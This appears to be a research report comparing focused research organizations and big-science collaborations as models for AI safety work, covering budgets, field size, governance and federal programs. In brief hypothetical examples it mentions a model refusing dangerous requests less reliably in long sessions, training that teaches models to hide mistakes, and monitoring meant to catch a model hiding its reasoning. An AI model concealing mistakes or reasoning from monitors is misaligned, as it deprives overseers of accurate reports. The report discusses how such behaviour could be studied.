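# Focused research organizations and big-science collaborations as models for AI safety engineering

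## What these organizations are and what safety work they might do

A focused research organization (FRO) is a nonprofit that works like a start-up, with a fixed lifetime and budget, and builds one tool, dataset or system that a field lacks. Big science is older and much larger in scale, and needs big budgets, shared facilities and many specialists under common management. Examples include the Human Genome Project and the detectors at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Both are directed programs, in which leaders or funders set the goal and divide the work instead of leaving each researcher to choose. Some people want AI safety research to copy these institutions, and others think this would fail. They disagree most about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend.

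A research lead decides which scientific questions a team pursues and judges whether the answers are right. Suppose she has three colleagues, and on Tuesday one of them notices that a model behaves oddly in long conversations. By Thursday all four have put aside their other work to investigate, without needing anyone else's approval. If the oddity turns out to be a bug in their own code, they have lost a week.

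With thirty engineers, $50 million and five years, the same lead has about $330,000 per person per year for pay, computing and everything else. In return, she has promised her funders a deliverable, which is a finished product such as a dataset or a test suite, and has agreed with them on an acceptance test to decide whether it is finished. Her schedule includes milestones (dated intermediate results that show whether the program is on course) and go/no-go points (planned decisions at which the program stops if its premise has failed). Her team can build things that a team of four would never get around to building, but she can no longer drop everything at short notice because thirty people's work depends on the plan.

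### What the engineers would do all day

Most technical safety work is now empirical. People train models, build tests, run experiments and write the software for all this. Suppose the lead suspects that a chatbot refuses dangerous requests less reliably when they come in the middle of a long programming job. Her team would test this in roughly these steps.

The team starts with the models. It only needs to prompt some of them. It fine-tunes others, which means continuing a model's training on a small, chosen set of examples, to get one copy with a known flaw and one without. The team then writes several hundred pairs of tasks, where the same request appears once by itself and once deep inside a coding session, and a grader (a script or a second model) that marks each answer as a refusal or not. Someone has to read a sample of the answers by hand to learn how often the grader is wrong. Because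 a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, the team repeats every pair. It also varies the length of the session and compares the refusal rates. Meanwhile, someone builds a sandbox (a closed computing environment where a model can run code without reaching anything real), a store for the transcripts, and a program that records what happens inside the model as it answers.

Very little of this work is specific to safety, and a good software engineer could do much of it in their first month. The lead chooses which suspicion to test at the start. At the end, she decides whether a drop in refusals shows what it seems to show, since the model may just have failed to notice the buried request.

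Apart Research's *About* page describes a real and fairly typical example of such a job. Apart is a safety nonprofit that studies harmful manipulation by AI systems, and its research scientists and "evaluation engineers" define risks, build benchmarks, evaluate advanced models and publish the findings. The mix of work across the field has moved in the same direction. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), which sorts research papers by subject, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and related attempts to understand models fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. Work on attacking models or constraining them (robustness, defense, threat modeling and capability control) rose from 18% to 60% over the same period. Agent foundations, the most theoretical branch, shrank from 17.6% to 0.6%. Some years in the series have fewer than fifty papers, so the overall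 trend is more reliable than the exact percentages. The percentages also count every paper equally, whether two theorists or twenty engineers wrote it.

How much of the work a team can do depends on which models it can use and its level of model access. Model access means what outside researchers may do with a model, from sending it prompts to inspecting or retraining its weights, the learned parameters. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, and usually a company owns it and keeps its weights private. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. In the example above, the team could run its paired test on a frontier model through an ordinary paid account, but it would need access to the weights to record the model's internal activity.

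### The models side by side

Adam Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded the nonprofit Convergent Research in 2021 to launch FROs. Their *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (2025) describes a typical FRO as a team of 10 to 30 full-time people who spend $20–50 million over three to seven years. The figures for the other five projects are rounded, commonly cited totals, useful for little beyond comparing sizes.

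| Project | Stated goal | People | Cost | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human Genome Project | Sequence the roughly three billion base pairs of human DNA | Researchers at 20 sequencing centers in six countries; no agreed total | About $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars | 1990–2003 |
| LIGO | Detect gravitational waves directly | About 1,000 scientists at the first detection in 2015 | About $1.1 billion in US funding over some 40 years | Construction from 1994; still running |
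| ATLAS (CMS is of similar size) | Record and analyze particle collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, including a search for the Higgs boson | About 3,000 scientific authors; more than 5,500 members | About 540 million Swiss francs in detector materials, without the accelerator | 1992 to the present |
| Human Brain Project | Simulate the human brain on computers; later, build digital infrastructure for brain research | About 500 scientists | About €600 million, some €400 million of it from the EU | 2013–2023 |
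| Protein Structure Initiative | Make the 3D structures of most proteins easy to obtain from their DNA sequences | Nine pilot centers at the start; no agreed total | About $900 million over three phases | 2000–2015 |
| Typical FRO | Build one tool, dataset or platform | 10–30 full-time staff | $20–50 million | 3–7 years |

The columns for people and cost don't always cover the same people. An ATLAS author may be a doctoral student whose salary is paid by a university, so she counts towards the headcount but not the cost, whereas everyone in an FRO's headcount is on its payroll. Even allowing generously for this, an FRO is much smaller. The genome project's budget would have paid for more than fifty FROs at the top of the range, before correcting for inflation. Wu (2023), in *Focused Research Organizations*, a piece for the Federation of American Scientists, treats the genome project and the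 Large Hadron Collider as related to FROs because they too produced tools and datasets that made new research possible, but describes them as "of a far larger size and scope".

FROs can start smaller than the range suggests. In 2026, Convergent Research, which had launched ten FROs in the United States, announced two in Britain with ARIA, the UK government's agency for high-risk research. Meridial, which is building a microscopy platform to track connections between brain cells in living animals, starts with £14 million, and Echo Labs, which wants to make the state of an ecosystem measurable, starts with £7 million. Neither concerns AI safety, but one of the five teams in the residency that Convergent ran with ARIA was working on hardware-enabled governance systems for AI, and Marblestone and Gamick list "controlling AI systems" among the problems they are considering for future FROs.

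An organization can be large, or have a single goal, without being an FRO. Resolution, a large alignment nonprofit that started in 2026, is pursuing a portfolio of theoretical and empirical bets, and its founders write that all of them could fail. An FRO would spend its budget on one deliverable. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024, has "one goal and one product", according to its website (quoted in Singh, 2026, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*). But it is a private company with about $8 billion in reported funding, and that description doesn't commit it to giving the rest of the field a tool or a dataset.

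### How many people there are to organize

The most detailed recent count of the field is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (September 2025). It lists 604 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety at 67 active organizations, up from an estimated 300 people in 2022. The fitted growth rate is 21% a year. About 500 more people work on policy, governance and advocacy.

The author listed every organization that a search turned up, looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn presence and published work, and then made "an intuitive guess" at the number of people. The list may omit university groups that do safety research under another name. Large companies are the hardest to count because outsiders cannot easily see who works on what. The author estimated 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, but one reader replied that DeepMind's team alone had passed 40.

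Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* (March 2026) provides a partial check on those three numbers. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked the big AI companies for their safety headcounts. When they declined, she turned to Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai counted 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Anthropic had 119 of them, three times the figure in the 2025 count. Part of the gap comes from Glass.ai's broad definition of safety staff, which included security staff, temporary fellows and even bug bounty participants. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low, but none offered a better number.

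Replacing the 85 people whom the earlier count gives those companies with the 373 raises the total for the field from 604 to about 890. Another reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* reached a similar estimate by noting that each revision of the count had raised the figures for past years. If the latest figures are low to the same degree, the true number is 50 to 100% higher, or roughly 900 to 1,200, though the author attributed some of those revisions to a change of method. A fair estimate is therefore between 600 and 1,200 people, but only the lower figure comes from counting organization by organization.

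Either way the whole field is smaller than the author list of ATLAS. Six hundred people would fill twenty FROs of thirty.

In the count's table, however, the median active organization has five people, close to the lead and her three colleagues. Only five of the listed organizations reach thirty: the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic, METR (which measures what AI systems can do), Google DeepMind and Apart Research. Some of the work happens in looser groups, such as the teams at Apart Research's weekend research hackathons, which have drawn more than 8,700 participants and 1,700 projects, about five people to a project. A thirty-person FRO that hired entirely from within the field would take one in twenty of the 604 people counted.

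### Six conditions

Supporters and opponents of using FROs or big collaborations for safety work disagree about whether alignment resembles the genome project in the ways that mattered, but rarely about what the project achieved. This report groups those ways into six conditions. Nobody in the dispute uses this grouping, and a single argument often bears on two or three of the conditions.

1. The goal can be specified. Someone must be able to write down, before the hiring starts, what the finished deliverable is and how to tell that it works. Doubts on this point usually start from the claim that alignment is pre-paradigmatic, which means that its researchers do not yet agree on the basic problems, methods or standards of success.

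2. Progress can be measured. A milestone needs something to measure, and often the only thing at hand is a proxy measure, a quantity that is easy to count and stands in for the result that people really want.

3. A few leads can direct the work. Thirty engineers produce a stream of small decisions and half-finished results, and either the lead can judge them all or she can safely leave some to others.

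4. The program can obtain its inputs. For a sequencing center these were machines, reagents and DNA. A safety program needs computing power, skilled staff and the right kind of model access, and some of its inputs belong to companies that may refuse.

5. The plan can outlast change. An FRO commits itself for three to seven years, so its deliverable has to be worth having at the end of that time, on models that did not exist at the beginning.

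6. The outputs can be shared. FROs and the big public collaborations exist to give their tools and data to everyone. A safety program might produce a method for breaking a model's safeguards, or a dataset that loses its value as a test once developers train on it.

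## The case for time-limited engineering organizations

FROs make tools and data for a whole field to use, and their inventors argue that nobody else has much reason to do so. According to *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine* (Rodriques and Marblestone, 2020), academic rewards discourage systematic teamwork, while commercial rewards encourage teamwork but discourage public goods. Universities reward people for their own papers, so a graduate student who spends four years making an instrument reliable enough for strangers to use will have little to publish at the end. Professional engineers would do the job better, but they cost more than most labs can pay. A company can pay them, but it has to earn the money back, so it charges for the tool, keeps it in-house or builds something more profitable.

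Marblestone and Gamick use DNA sequencing to show how much one capability can matter. Over two decades, the cost of sequencing a million base pairs fell from more than $5,000 to less than a penny. That made many kinds of research possible, such as identifying species from air and water samples, and the technology's early developers had not foreseen a lot of them. Marblestone and Gamick attribute the fall in cost to a lucky mixture of the Human Genome Project, academic discovery and industry, and they don't want to rely on luck for future capabilities. They think science has perhaps 100 to 200 missing capabilities that an FRO could supply. That estimate is little more than a guess, because it comes from their own early survey of research fields, and they have a stake in it because their organization exists to fill such gaps.

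Governments already pay for directed research in other ways. At DARPA, the US military's research agency, a program manager coordinates teams employed by different universities and companies, each doing part of the work, whereas an FRO employs the whole team itself. National laboratories can take on large engineering projects, but *Get involved*, Convergent Research's FAQ for people considering proposing an FRO, describes big scientific institutions as slow to respond to new opportunities. Convergent does not compare FROs with contract-research firms, which do research for a fee.

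### From a policy memo to a dozen organizations

Sam Rodriques and Adam Marblestone wrote their 2020 memo as fellows of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) and addressed it to the next US administration. They wanted the government to set up four FROs a year for four years, at a total cost of about $1 billion. Each would get $25–75 million over five to seven years, which was about ten times a typical academic grant and close to the cost of the Allen Institute's Mouse Brain Atlas, roughly $55 million.

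Rodriques and Marblestone required an FRO to be transformative and focused. Being transformative usually meant building a new capability that makes later research cheaper, faster or more reliable. Being focused meant having numerical targets or a concrete design goal, a limited scope and an end date. They wanted the end date because organizations age and drift from their missions, and they would allow a renewal only if it was expected to have as much impact as the original investment.

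Focus has a drawback, which proponents of focused research organizations (FROs) accepted openly. If the staff of an FRO discover something interesting outside its mission, they should tell outside researchers about it and get back to work. An AI safety FRO would often leave others to investigate odd model behavior that a team of four would drop everything to study. This matters less in DNA sequencing than in alignment, where an unexplained behavior may turn out to be more important than the tool the team was building.

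Federal money was slow to come, so philanthropists paid for the first FROs. Convergent has secured almost $400 million from more than thirty individuals and institutions since 2021. Its founders presented the idea to scientists in a 2022 comment in *Nature*. *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups*, by Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues, described FROs as a way to do mid-scale projects that academia, venture capitalists and government labs don't tackle.

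By fall 2025, when Marblestone and Gamick published their *Field Notes*, Convergent had launched almost a dozen FROs. These could now be somewhat cheaper and shorter-lived than those described in the 2020 memo. The two founders still believed that most research belonged in existing institutions, but they had changed their minds about some things, mainly milestones.

### How an FRO works

Someone first has to notice that a tool is missing. According to Marblestone and Gamick, scientists rarely write down ideas for new tools, because they have experiments to do and no funder has asked for such ideas. Convergent therefore interviews researchers, runs workshops and puts out open calls. A team with an idea sends in a few pages, which Convergent's staff check with experts in the field.

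Convergent Research next looks for a donor in its network who might pay for the project, because it does not fund FROs itself. It helps the team develop the idea only if it finds enough interest. However much scientists want a missing tool, an FRO cannot build it unless a donor wants it enough to pay for it. The founders then write a long technical proposal, with specific milestones and a plan for passing on the technology, and outside experts review it. Convergent Research also consults experts on risks to society, and has ruled out three or four ideas because they could do too much harm.

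Convergent publishes a list of common near-misses for FROs. A lab that wants more money for its existing work should stay a lab, and a start-up that could attract investors should stay a start-up. Convergent also discourages hiring twenty of the best researchers to work on their own ideas in one building, and directly attacking the biggest intellectual challenge in a field. Proposing an FRO to "solve alignment" would be this last mistake. In FAS's *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, an interview from December 2025, Marblestone similarly told would-be founders to say what they will build and why it is far better than what exists, and not to propose solving a general area or investigating a question.

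Once a project has a donor, the founders hire a full-time team, ideally with most of the budget already promised. They need the money early because it is hard for a fast-moving organization to raise more halfway through. Convergent would also like to give some teams just enough money to face the first difficulties and find out whether a full-sized FRO makes sense. Rodriques now treats the usual five-year lifetime as a guideline and told FAS that three or seven years would be fine if the mission requires it.

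Critics worried early on that good scientists would not give up academic freedom or job security to join an organization with an end date. Marblestone and Gamick report that this has not been a problem, and that recruits include former department chairs and people who helped found corporate research labs. They admit that FROs have to work hard to compete with big technology companies for some highly paid positions. This would be harder for a safety FRO than for most, because it would need engineers who have trained and tested large models, and those companies want the same people.

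#### Why the milestones changed

Many early FRO proposals copied DARPA's practice of writing numerical milestones, both intermediate and final, into contracts. Suppose a safety FRO has promised a test suite for long coding sessions, and its contract requires 2,000 tasks by month 12. In month 9, the engineers find that the newest models all behave perfectly on these tasks, probably because the tasks look too much like tests. The engineers should stop and redesign them. But the funder will count tasks in month 12, so the team has a strong reason to write the remaining 500 anyway.

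Marblestone and Gamick moved away from fixed goals because they found it hard to predict the right milestones years in advance, and because teams learned most from trying things and failing. They also could not simply copy the measures start-ups use, such as users, revenue and funding rounds, because these are poor measures of a team's progress toward a new research capability.

They now advise FRO leaders to keep a stable aim, which they call a North Star, and to set intermediate goals that are specific but can change. The team revises its near-term goals several times a year and keeps go/no-go points so that a project can still end early. The lowest level of the plan is a quarterly list of practical tasks, such as "rerun sample set 57".

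For the hypothetical test suite, the North Star might be to let developers learn before release whether a model's refusals hold up over a long session. The 2,000 tasks would be a near-term goal, which the team could drop in month 9 without breaking a promise. At a go/no-go point at the end of the first year, the team might check whether results on any such test predict how models behave with real users, because if they don't, writing better tasks won't help.

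Letting a team revise its near-term goals every few months seems clearly better for research, but it makes the funder's job harder. The team will seldom miss a goal, and it is hard to tell from outside whether the goals are changing because the team is learning or because it has no clear direction.

#### Who watches the team

Convergent sits on the boards of FROs, acts as a go-between with their funders, and tries to hold teams to their most important milestones. When a team needs to change direction, Convergent can argue for the change and help reorganize the leadership. It also recommends executive coaches, along with operational and technical managers from industry, because graduate schools rarely teach scientists how to run a large project. Some founders have struggled to make big decisions quickly or to release something before it felt perfect.

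This oversight comes from outside the FRO, but Convergent is not neutral. It helped choose the project, improve its proposal and find its donors, so it has its own reasons to want a struggling FRO to survive. A go/no-go decision would be more convincing if someone with no stake in the outcome made it.

#### Where the work goes afterwards

An FRO has to plan for its own end from the beginning. Marblestone and Gamick sort the possible homes for its work into lasting foundations (".org"), state-supported public services (".gov") and companies (".com"). Whichever home the FRO chooses, academics and nonprofits keep free use of its intellectual property for research. Each FRO also has an impact committee that advises the team and introduces it to people who might use or adopt its work.

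Marblestone and Gamick insist that a working prototype is not enough, and that the team has to find users while it is still building. [C]Worthy, an FRO that models ocean carbon removal, got help packaging and distributing its models from CarbonPlan, an established climate-data nonprofit. Rodriques told FAS that some founders think their funding lets them ignore everyone else. He strongly disagrees, because publishing early and talking to funders shows a team when it is making something nobody needs.

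### What the first FROs have achieved

Parallel Squared Technology Institute has perhaps the most specific result. It works on proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins, and recently described methods that let scientists analyze nearly thirty times as many samples in parallel. Marblestone told FAS that FROs had improved the cost-performance of proteomics 27-fold. The two figures probably describe the same advance, which other scientists can check by trying the methods.

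E11 Bio is further from its goal, which is to build an imaging system that makes mapping brain wiring a hundred times cheaper. Marblestone reports new methods that "could help" make it affordable to map entire mammalian brains. These methods are progress, but they have not yet achieved the hundredfold reduction.

Lean is the best-known project on the list, and the one whose success is hardest to attribute. It is a language in which mathematicians write proofs so that a computer can check every step. Marblestone and Gamick identified it early as shared infrastructure, and it has since become important for AI systems that prove theorems. Marblestone also credits software from FROs with helping to create an AI-for-mathematics industry that now includes companies worth over $1 billion. However, Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, years before the first FRO. Convergent's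 support may well have made Lean better and more widely used, but Convergent did not have to find out whether the basic idea worked.

Forest Neurotech, which develops minimally invasive brain–computer interfaces, saved months of work by getting early access to another company's ultrasound chip. Marblestone says that FROs have put new neural devices into human studies unusually quickly and safely. alexaraki, the founder of a different project, writes in *What I did wrong with Artemis* that Forest has since made an "exit" to a company called Merge Labs. A move into a company is one of the endings Convergent plans for, but whether it counts as a success on Convergent's own terms depends on how much of the technology other researchers can still use.

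FROs have also released large datasets, including one on how drugs interact with their targets, and a few have become new nonprofits. Nearly all of this information comes from Convergent's own leaders. FAS is not a detached interviewer either, since it published the original memo and its chief executive was interviewing two of its former fellows. Neither the interview nor *Field Notes* cites an outside evaluation of results. Marblestone says Convergent had all its FROs extensively peer reviewed, but reviewing a proposal is different from checking, five years later, whether the money was well spent.

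Such a check would be difficult even for a neutral evaluator, because it requires estimating what the same $30 million would have produced in a university or a company. About a dozen FROs are spread over almost as many fields, so there is no good comparison group. Rodriques himself told FAS that the model is "still an experiment".

Artemis, a $35 million plan to develop better animal models than mice for medical research, never became a working FRO. The founder started it in 2024, without a co-founder, and shut it down in December 2025. alexaraki never states outright that no funder came forward, but much of the essay is about looking for one. The founder had badly overestimated the number of potential funders. Fewer than ten people in the world have more than $1 billion in liquid wealth, are giving it away now and want to understand the science in question.

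Money may not have been the only problem. Mentors with experience of DARPA-style agencies suggested that Artemis had picked the wrong problem, or the wrong solution to the right one, and the founder accepts that both could be true. In the essay, the founder also complains that FROs often begin with fixed milestones and a large sum committed in advance, which makes it hard to change the plan while looking for a funder. The founder does not mention Convergent, but the complaint would apply to its process too, since a Convergent team sets specific milestones in its proposal and gets most of its freedom to revise them after launch.

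Donors' interest in AI would help an AI safety FRO raise money. The founder of Artemis found it hard to interest donors in animal models when they wanted to hear about AI. But an AI safety FRO would still need to raise tens of millions of dollars from a few people, and one or two refusals could end it.

### Attempts to use the model for AI safety

The clearest test so far was the residency Convergent ran with ARIA. Convergent invited proposals in areas ARIA had already chosen, including mathematics for safe AI, which ARIA also funds through its Safeguarded AI program. The residency received nearly 100 applications and gave five founding teams six months to develop their ideas. One team worked on hardware-enabled governance, which usually means building mechanisms into AI chips or data centers that let outsiders verify or limit what people use them for.

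The two projects that became FROs in April 2026, Meridial and Echo Labs, were not about AI safety. ARIA's *Designing organisations for unsolved problems* (2026) and Convergent Research's press release both leave out what happened to the other teams. The hardware team may have failed to persuade ARIA, found money elsewhere or needed more time. Because the reason is unknown, it would be a mistake to treat the result as evidence that safety projects make bad FROs.

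Convergent is interested in controlling AI systems but has not yet launched an FRO for that purpose. Of the FROs it has launched, Lean is probably the closest. Marblestone and Gamick hope that AI systems will use Lean to prove theorems about software, which could make the software more secure and so help protect the computers that AI systems run on. These proofs would not show that the AI systems themselves pursue the right aims.

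Evan Miyazono founded Atlas Computing, a small nonprofit that works on neglected AI risks, and is also a research fellow at Convergent Research. His profile there, *Evan Miyazono*, describes his subject as bottlenecks in AI security. In August 2025 he told Atlas Computing's supporters that two of his projects made more sense at the scale of a focused research organization, and that he would do much of the work on them at Convergent. The projects were hardware governance and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification.

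According to *Sourcing owners for neglected AI risks*, an undated copy of Atlas Computing's home page on another website, Miyazono is designing an FRO with Convergent to build tools that write and check formal specifications. This would fit the FRO model, with a definite product and a whole field of possible users, but the page describes only a design, which is some way from a funded organization.

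Atlas Computing also has an incubator. Its job advertisement, *Incubated Founder*, invites specialists to spend six months to two years turning a rough idea into a plan that donors will fund. The first group will work on securing AI infrastructure. Possible projects include preventing theft of model weights, protecting models from tampering, and finding a way to prove that a data center is running or studying models rather than training new ones. Atlas offers founders $150,000 to $250,000 a year, and more for some senior people. This lets them leave a good job before they have a donor, which might have helped the founder of Artemis, who lists quitting the day job as a mistake.

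By the end, founders should have a team, experts who find the plan plausible, and users who have conditionally promised to adopt the result. They then ask funders such as Coefficient Giving for an initial $10 million or so. This is half the minimum for a typical FRO, though Convergent invites donors to anchor a new one for the same amount. Atlas doesn't require its founders to start FROs, and a successful plan could lead to a company or a think tank instead.

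Atlas has been a separate nonprofit since 2025, although one job board lists Convergent as the employer for the incubator. The link that both organizations confirm is Miyazono's fellowship. In February 2026, Atlas was still "deep in recruiting and fundraising" for its new strategy (Miyazono, 2026, *Atlas Computing updates*).

### The federal program

The US government has adopted part of the 2020 proposal at a larger scale. In December 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced Tech Labs, a program of up to $1 billion for independent research teams. By May 2026 NSF had renamed the program X-Labs and promised $1.5 billion over the next decade. The new name matches an earlier proposal by Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The American Institute of Physics reported that he had called for 25 federally funded X-Labs, each with $10–50 million a year for seven years.

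R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered* describes a staged selection process. In the first phase, each team gets up to $1.5 million and nine months to form and plan its project. NSF then decides which teams continue. Those that do get $10–50 million a year for two to three years, and can get the same again after another go/no-go decision. A team that completes every phase could therefore receive between about $40 million and $300 million. The upper figure is several times the budget of an ordinary FRO.

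The staged decisions would suit research whose premise might fail, as long as teams know how NSF will judge them. When R&D World reported on the program in summer 2026, NSF had not yet written the criteria for the first decision, and its officials answered many questions by saying they would work out the details with each team. Marblestone and Gamick recommend similar flexibility for milestones, but a team can plan for changing goals more easily than for an unknown standard of success.

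NSF also wants a different result from X-Labs, which it hopes will produce commercially viable platforms ready for private investors to expand. Erwin Gianchandani, who leads the responsible NSF directorate, described the aim as bridging the "valley of death" between a laboratory prototype and a successful product, according to The Scientist's *NSF Announces New Tech Labs Initiative*. Marblestone and Gamick use the same phrase, but say that bridging the valley is not the main purpose of FROs. In the FAS interview, Rodriques had urged NSF to support work that is deeply pre-commercial or open source, because private investors already fund the rest. Many safety tools would be the kind of work he wanted NSF to support. For example, a free test that reveals a flaw in a company's model may be valuable to everyone but attract no investors.

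NSF has chosen five topics for 2026: scientific instruments, quantum systems, AI for physical systems, the path from biological sequence to function, and the physical limits of computation. None of their titles mentions AI safety. NSF announced the last three in September and has since asked for suggestions for more topics, so a safety topic remains possible. According to AIP, NSF originally expected to select teams in the first half of 2026. R&D World later reported that the planning phase would start in December, and as of autumn 2026 NSF had not yet listed any winners on its program page.

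## The case for a large shared collaboration

Some researchers think AI safety needs a much larger institution than an FRO, or even an X-Lab, which might receive $300 million. Their model is CERN, where many countries pay for one facility and thousands of scientists use it. Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist, makes this argument for academic AI research in general. He estimates that a few elite universities sharing a computer center could raise at most $10–100 million, which would buy no more than a hundredth of the computing they need.

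Safety researchers run into the same limit as physicists who wanted to collide protons at energies no university could reach. Suppose a researcher suspects that one stage of training teaches models to hide their mistakes. The cleanest experiment is to train the same large model several times from scratch, changing only that stage. Her university can't afford even one such run, and a company that could afford it has customers waiting to use the computers.

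*AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) criticizes governments for making AI policy without verified measurements or agreed technical standards. Finlay, who runs the nonprofit Partnership on AI, points to CERN as evidence that countries can build scientific infrastructure together.

### How ATLAS and CMS run

ATLAS and CMS are the two largest detectors at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's proton accelerator. CERN pays for the accelerator out of its member states' contributions, but universities and laboratories around the world build most of the detectors. Wells (2022), in *Organization and governance of the large LHC experimental collaborations*, explains how a detector gets started. Physicists form a group and propose a design. A committee of independent experts reviews the science, and then CERN's Research Board considers the finances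 and the demands on CERN's own staff. After approval, the expert committee keeps checking progress against the agreed milestones and reports any delays to the experiment, CERN and the funders.

Each institute's commitments go into a memorandum of understanding. Nordberg (2022), in *How do Large Collaborations Work?*, compares this to a potluck, because each group contributes a finished piece of the detector instead of money. Members also pay a kind of tax to cover whatever no group has offered to supply. ATLAS capped construction costs at 475 million Swiss francs in 1995 prices, excluding staff, research and prototypes. It had no central reserve for overruns, and its memorandum was not legally binding. If a part runs into trouble, the collaboration's leader has to negotiate a solution and report to a board that includes the funding agencies.

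Before an institute could start manufacturing a part, it had to write a technical design report setting out how the part would work, how well it had to perform and what it would cost. The part then had to pass a design review and a production readiness review.

The leader is called a spokesperson, a role that Nordberg stresses is different from a chief executive's. According to ATLAS's *The Collaboration*, a Collaboration Board with one vote per institute elects the spokesperson for two years and can re-elect them once. A technical coordinator monitors the detector as a whole, and a resource coordinator looks after money and people. None of them can simply order around a professor in Tokyo whose salary comes from a Japanese university. Working groups compare the options and recommend one, and managers put off the hardest choices for as long as the schedule allows. CMS has its own spokesperson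 and board of institutes, and works under the same CERN rules.

ATLAS is much stricter about publication. Araque Espinosa, Baldi Levcovitz and colleagues (2020), in *A continuous integration and web framework*, describe the steps:

1. A team proposes an analysis and states its main physics goals. ATLAS appoints an editorial board to review the work.
2. The board checks the analysis and decides whether it is worth publishing in the proposed form.
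3. The draft goes to the entire collaboration for comments, and the team discusses them at an approval meeting.
4. A revised draft goes round a second time.
5. The chair of the publication committee signs it off, followed by the spokesperson, who is ultimately responsible for its scientific quality.

The paper goes to a journal only after this internal review, and the journal sends it to its own referees. This much checking makes sense because almost nobody outside the collaboration can repeat the experiment. The main exception is CMS, which has a different design and studies collisions at the same accelerator. A safety collaboration that had the only copy of a large model would have the same problem, and would need either a similar internal review or a second team with its own model.

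### An exact instrument for open questions

The ATLAS detector is 44 meters long, weighs 7,000 tonnes and has about 100 million electronic channels. Its builders had to meet precise targets, such as measuring the momentum of a muon (a heavy relative of the electron) to within about 10% at the highest energies they cared about. An engineer can test a target like that without knowing what the detector will find.

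Nobody promised the funders a discovery, and the detector met its specification regardless of what it found. Physicists hoped to find the Higgs boson, and they did in 2012. Many also hoped for the extra particles predicted by a theory called supersymmetry, but those have not been found. ATLAS (2021) announced that the collaboration had submitted 1,000 papers on LHC collision data by June 2021, and their subjects went far beyond the Higgs.

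The most useful idea that safety research can take from particle physics is probably to fund shared research tools with specifications that can be checked. A funder could require a team to deliver ten models, trained identically except for one stage and saved every thousand training steps, along with a searchable record of all the training data and software that records any internal signal a researcher asks for. An engineer can check every item on that list, whereas a funder can't sensibly require a team to discover by year five how to make a model honest. Researchers who disagree completely about alignment could all use the resulting models and tools.

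A big-science project can also be a directed program for only part of its life. ATLAS was a directed program while its members were building the detector, because each group had to deliver a part that fitted everyone else's. Once the data arrived, members could choose what to look for. Nordberg writes that the physics culture is strong during design, the engineering culture is stronger during construction, and the physics culture returns when the analysis starts.

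Physicists, however, could derive their detector specifications from theory. The Standard Model, which describes the known particles, predicted how a Higgs boson of any given mass would decay, so they could calculate how precisely a detector had to measure the decay products. Alignment researchers have no comparable theory for working out whether to save a model's internal signals, its training data or something else, so they could specify the ten models exactly and later find that they had chosen the wrong ones.

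### Growing from small groups

*Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up*, an essay on the alignment research website Alignment Forum, argues that AI safety lacks three things that would make it big science. The first is shared infrastructure, since AI companies own most of the computing power and are increasingly secretive about their work. The second is a shared goal. Companies, governments and academics each have their own agendas, and competition divides the companies further. The third is a founding science. Safety researchers borrow from physics, neuroscience, mathematics and computer science, but they have no common framework and describe the basic problem inconsistently.

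The essay divides big science into two types. In top-down projects, such as the Manhattan Project and the Human Genome Project, a government picks a narrow goal and gathers the people to reach it. In bottom-up projects, such as CERN and the large telescopes, scientists who need something none of them can afford together ask governments to fund it. The author prefers the second type for AI safety because a government might choose the wrong goal, and it could be too late by the time anyone noticed.

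The author admits that a top-down program is more likely. A serious accident, rivalry between countries or an engineering breakthrough would push governments or companies to take charge. Probably only a breakthrough in basic science would lead to the bottom-up version. The UK's AI Security Institute is a partial exception to the author's pessimism about central direction, since it has clear safety objectives but leaves room for pure research.

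The alternative is to start with small trading zones, a term historians of science use for places where people from different fields work on the same object without agreeing on everything else. The object might be one assumption in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. For example, a statistician, an engineer and a regulator could spend six months testing only a developer's assumption that its monitoring software would detect a model hiding its reasoning. If enough such groups exist, the author expects them to coordinate and form larger zones. The essay calls this approach "fractal" because the larger zones would work in the same way as the small ones.

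ATLAS grew somewhat like this. By Nordberg's account, informal groups began planning in the mid-1980s, and separate proposals merged into a formal letter of intent in 1992. But those groups had a strong reason to merge, because there would be only one LHC, with room for only a few detectors. Safety groups can each rent their own computers, so a hundred small trading zones might stay separate unless a shared facility offers them something they can't get on their own.

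### What a "CERN for AI" would build

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus suggested a "CERN for AI" at a summit in Geneva in 2017, and people have disagreed about what the term means ever since. According to the GCSP, a security-policy center, it could mean training frontier models, building socially useful applications or doing basic research, including safety research. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) distinguishes five concepts of a "CERN for AI".

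The most detailed plan that includes safety research is *Building CERN for AI*, an early 2025 blueprint from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank. Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who lead a confederation of European AI laboratories, want a closer copy of CERN. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, they argue mainly from Europe's dependence on American technology and don't discuss safety research, but they make the clearest case for CERN's form of government. France, Germany and the European Commission have backed a Frontier AI Initiative, which CFG supports in *Frontier AI initiative*. In the United States, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers how a government could reduce the risks of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental tasks. She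 takes no position on whether a government should build AGI.

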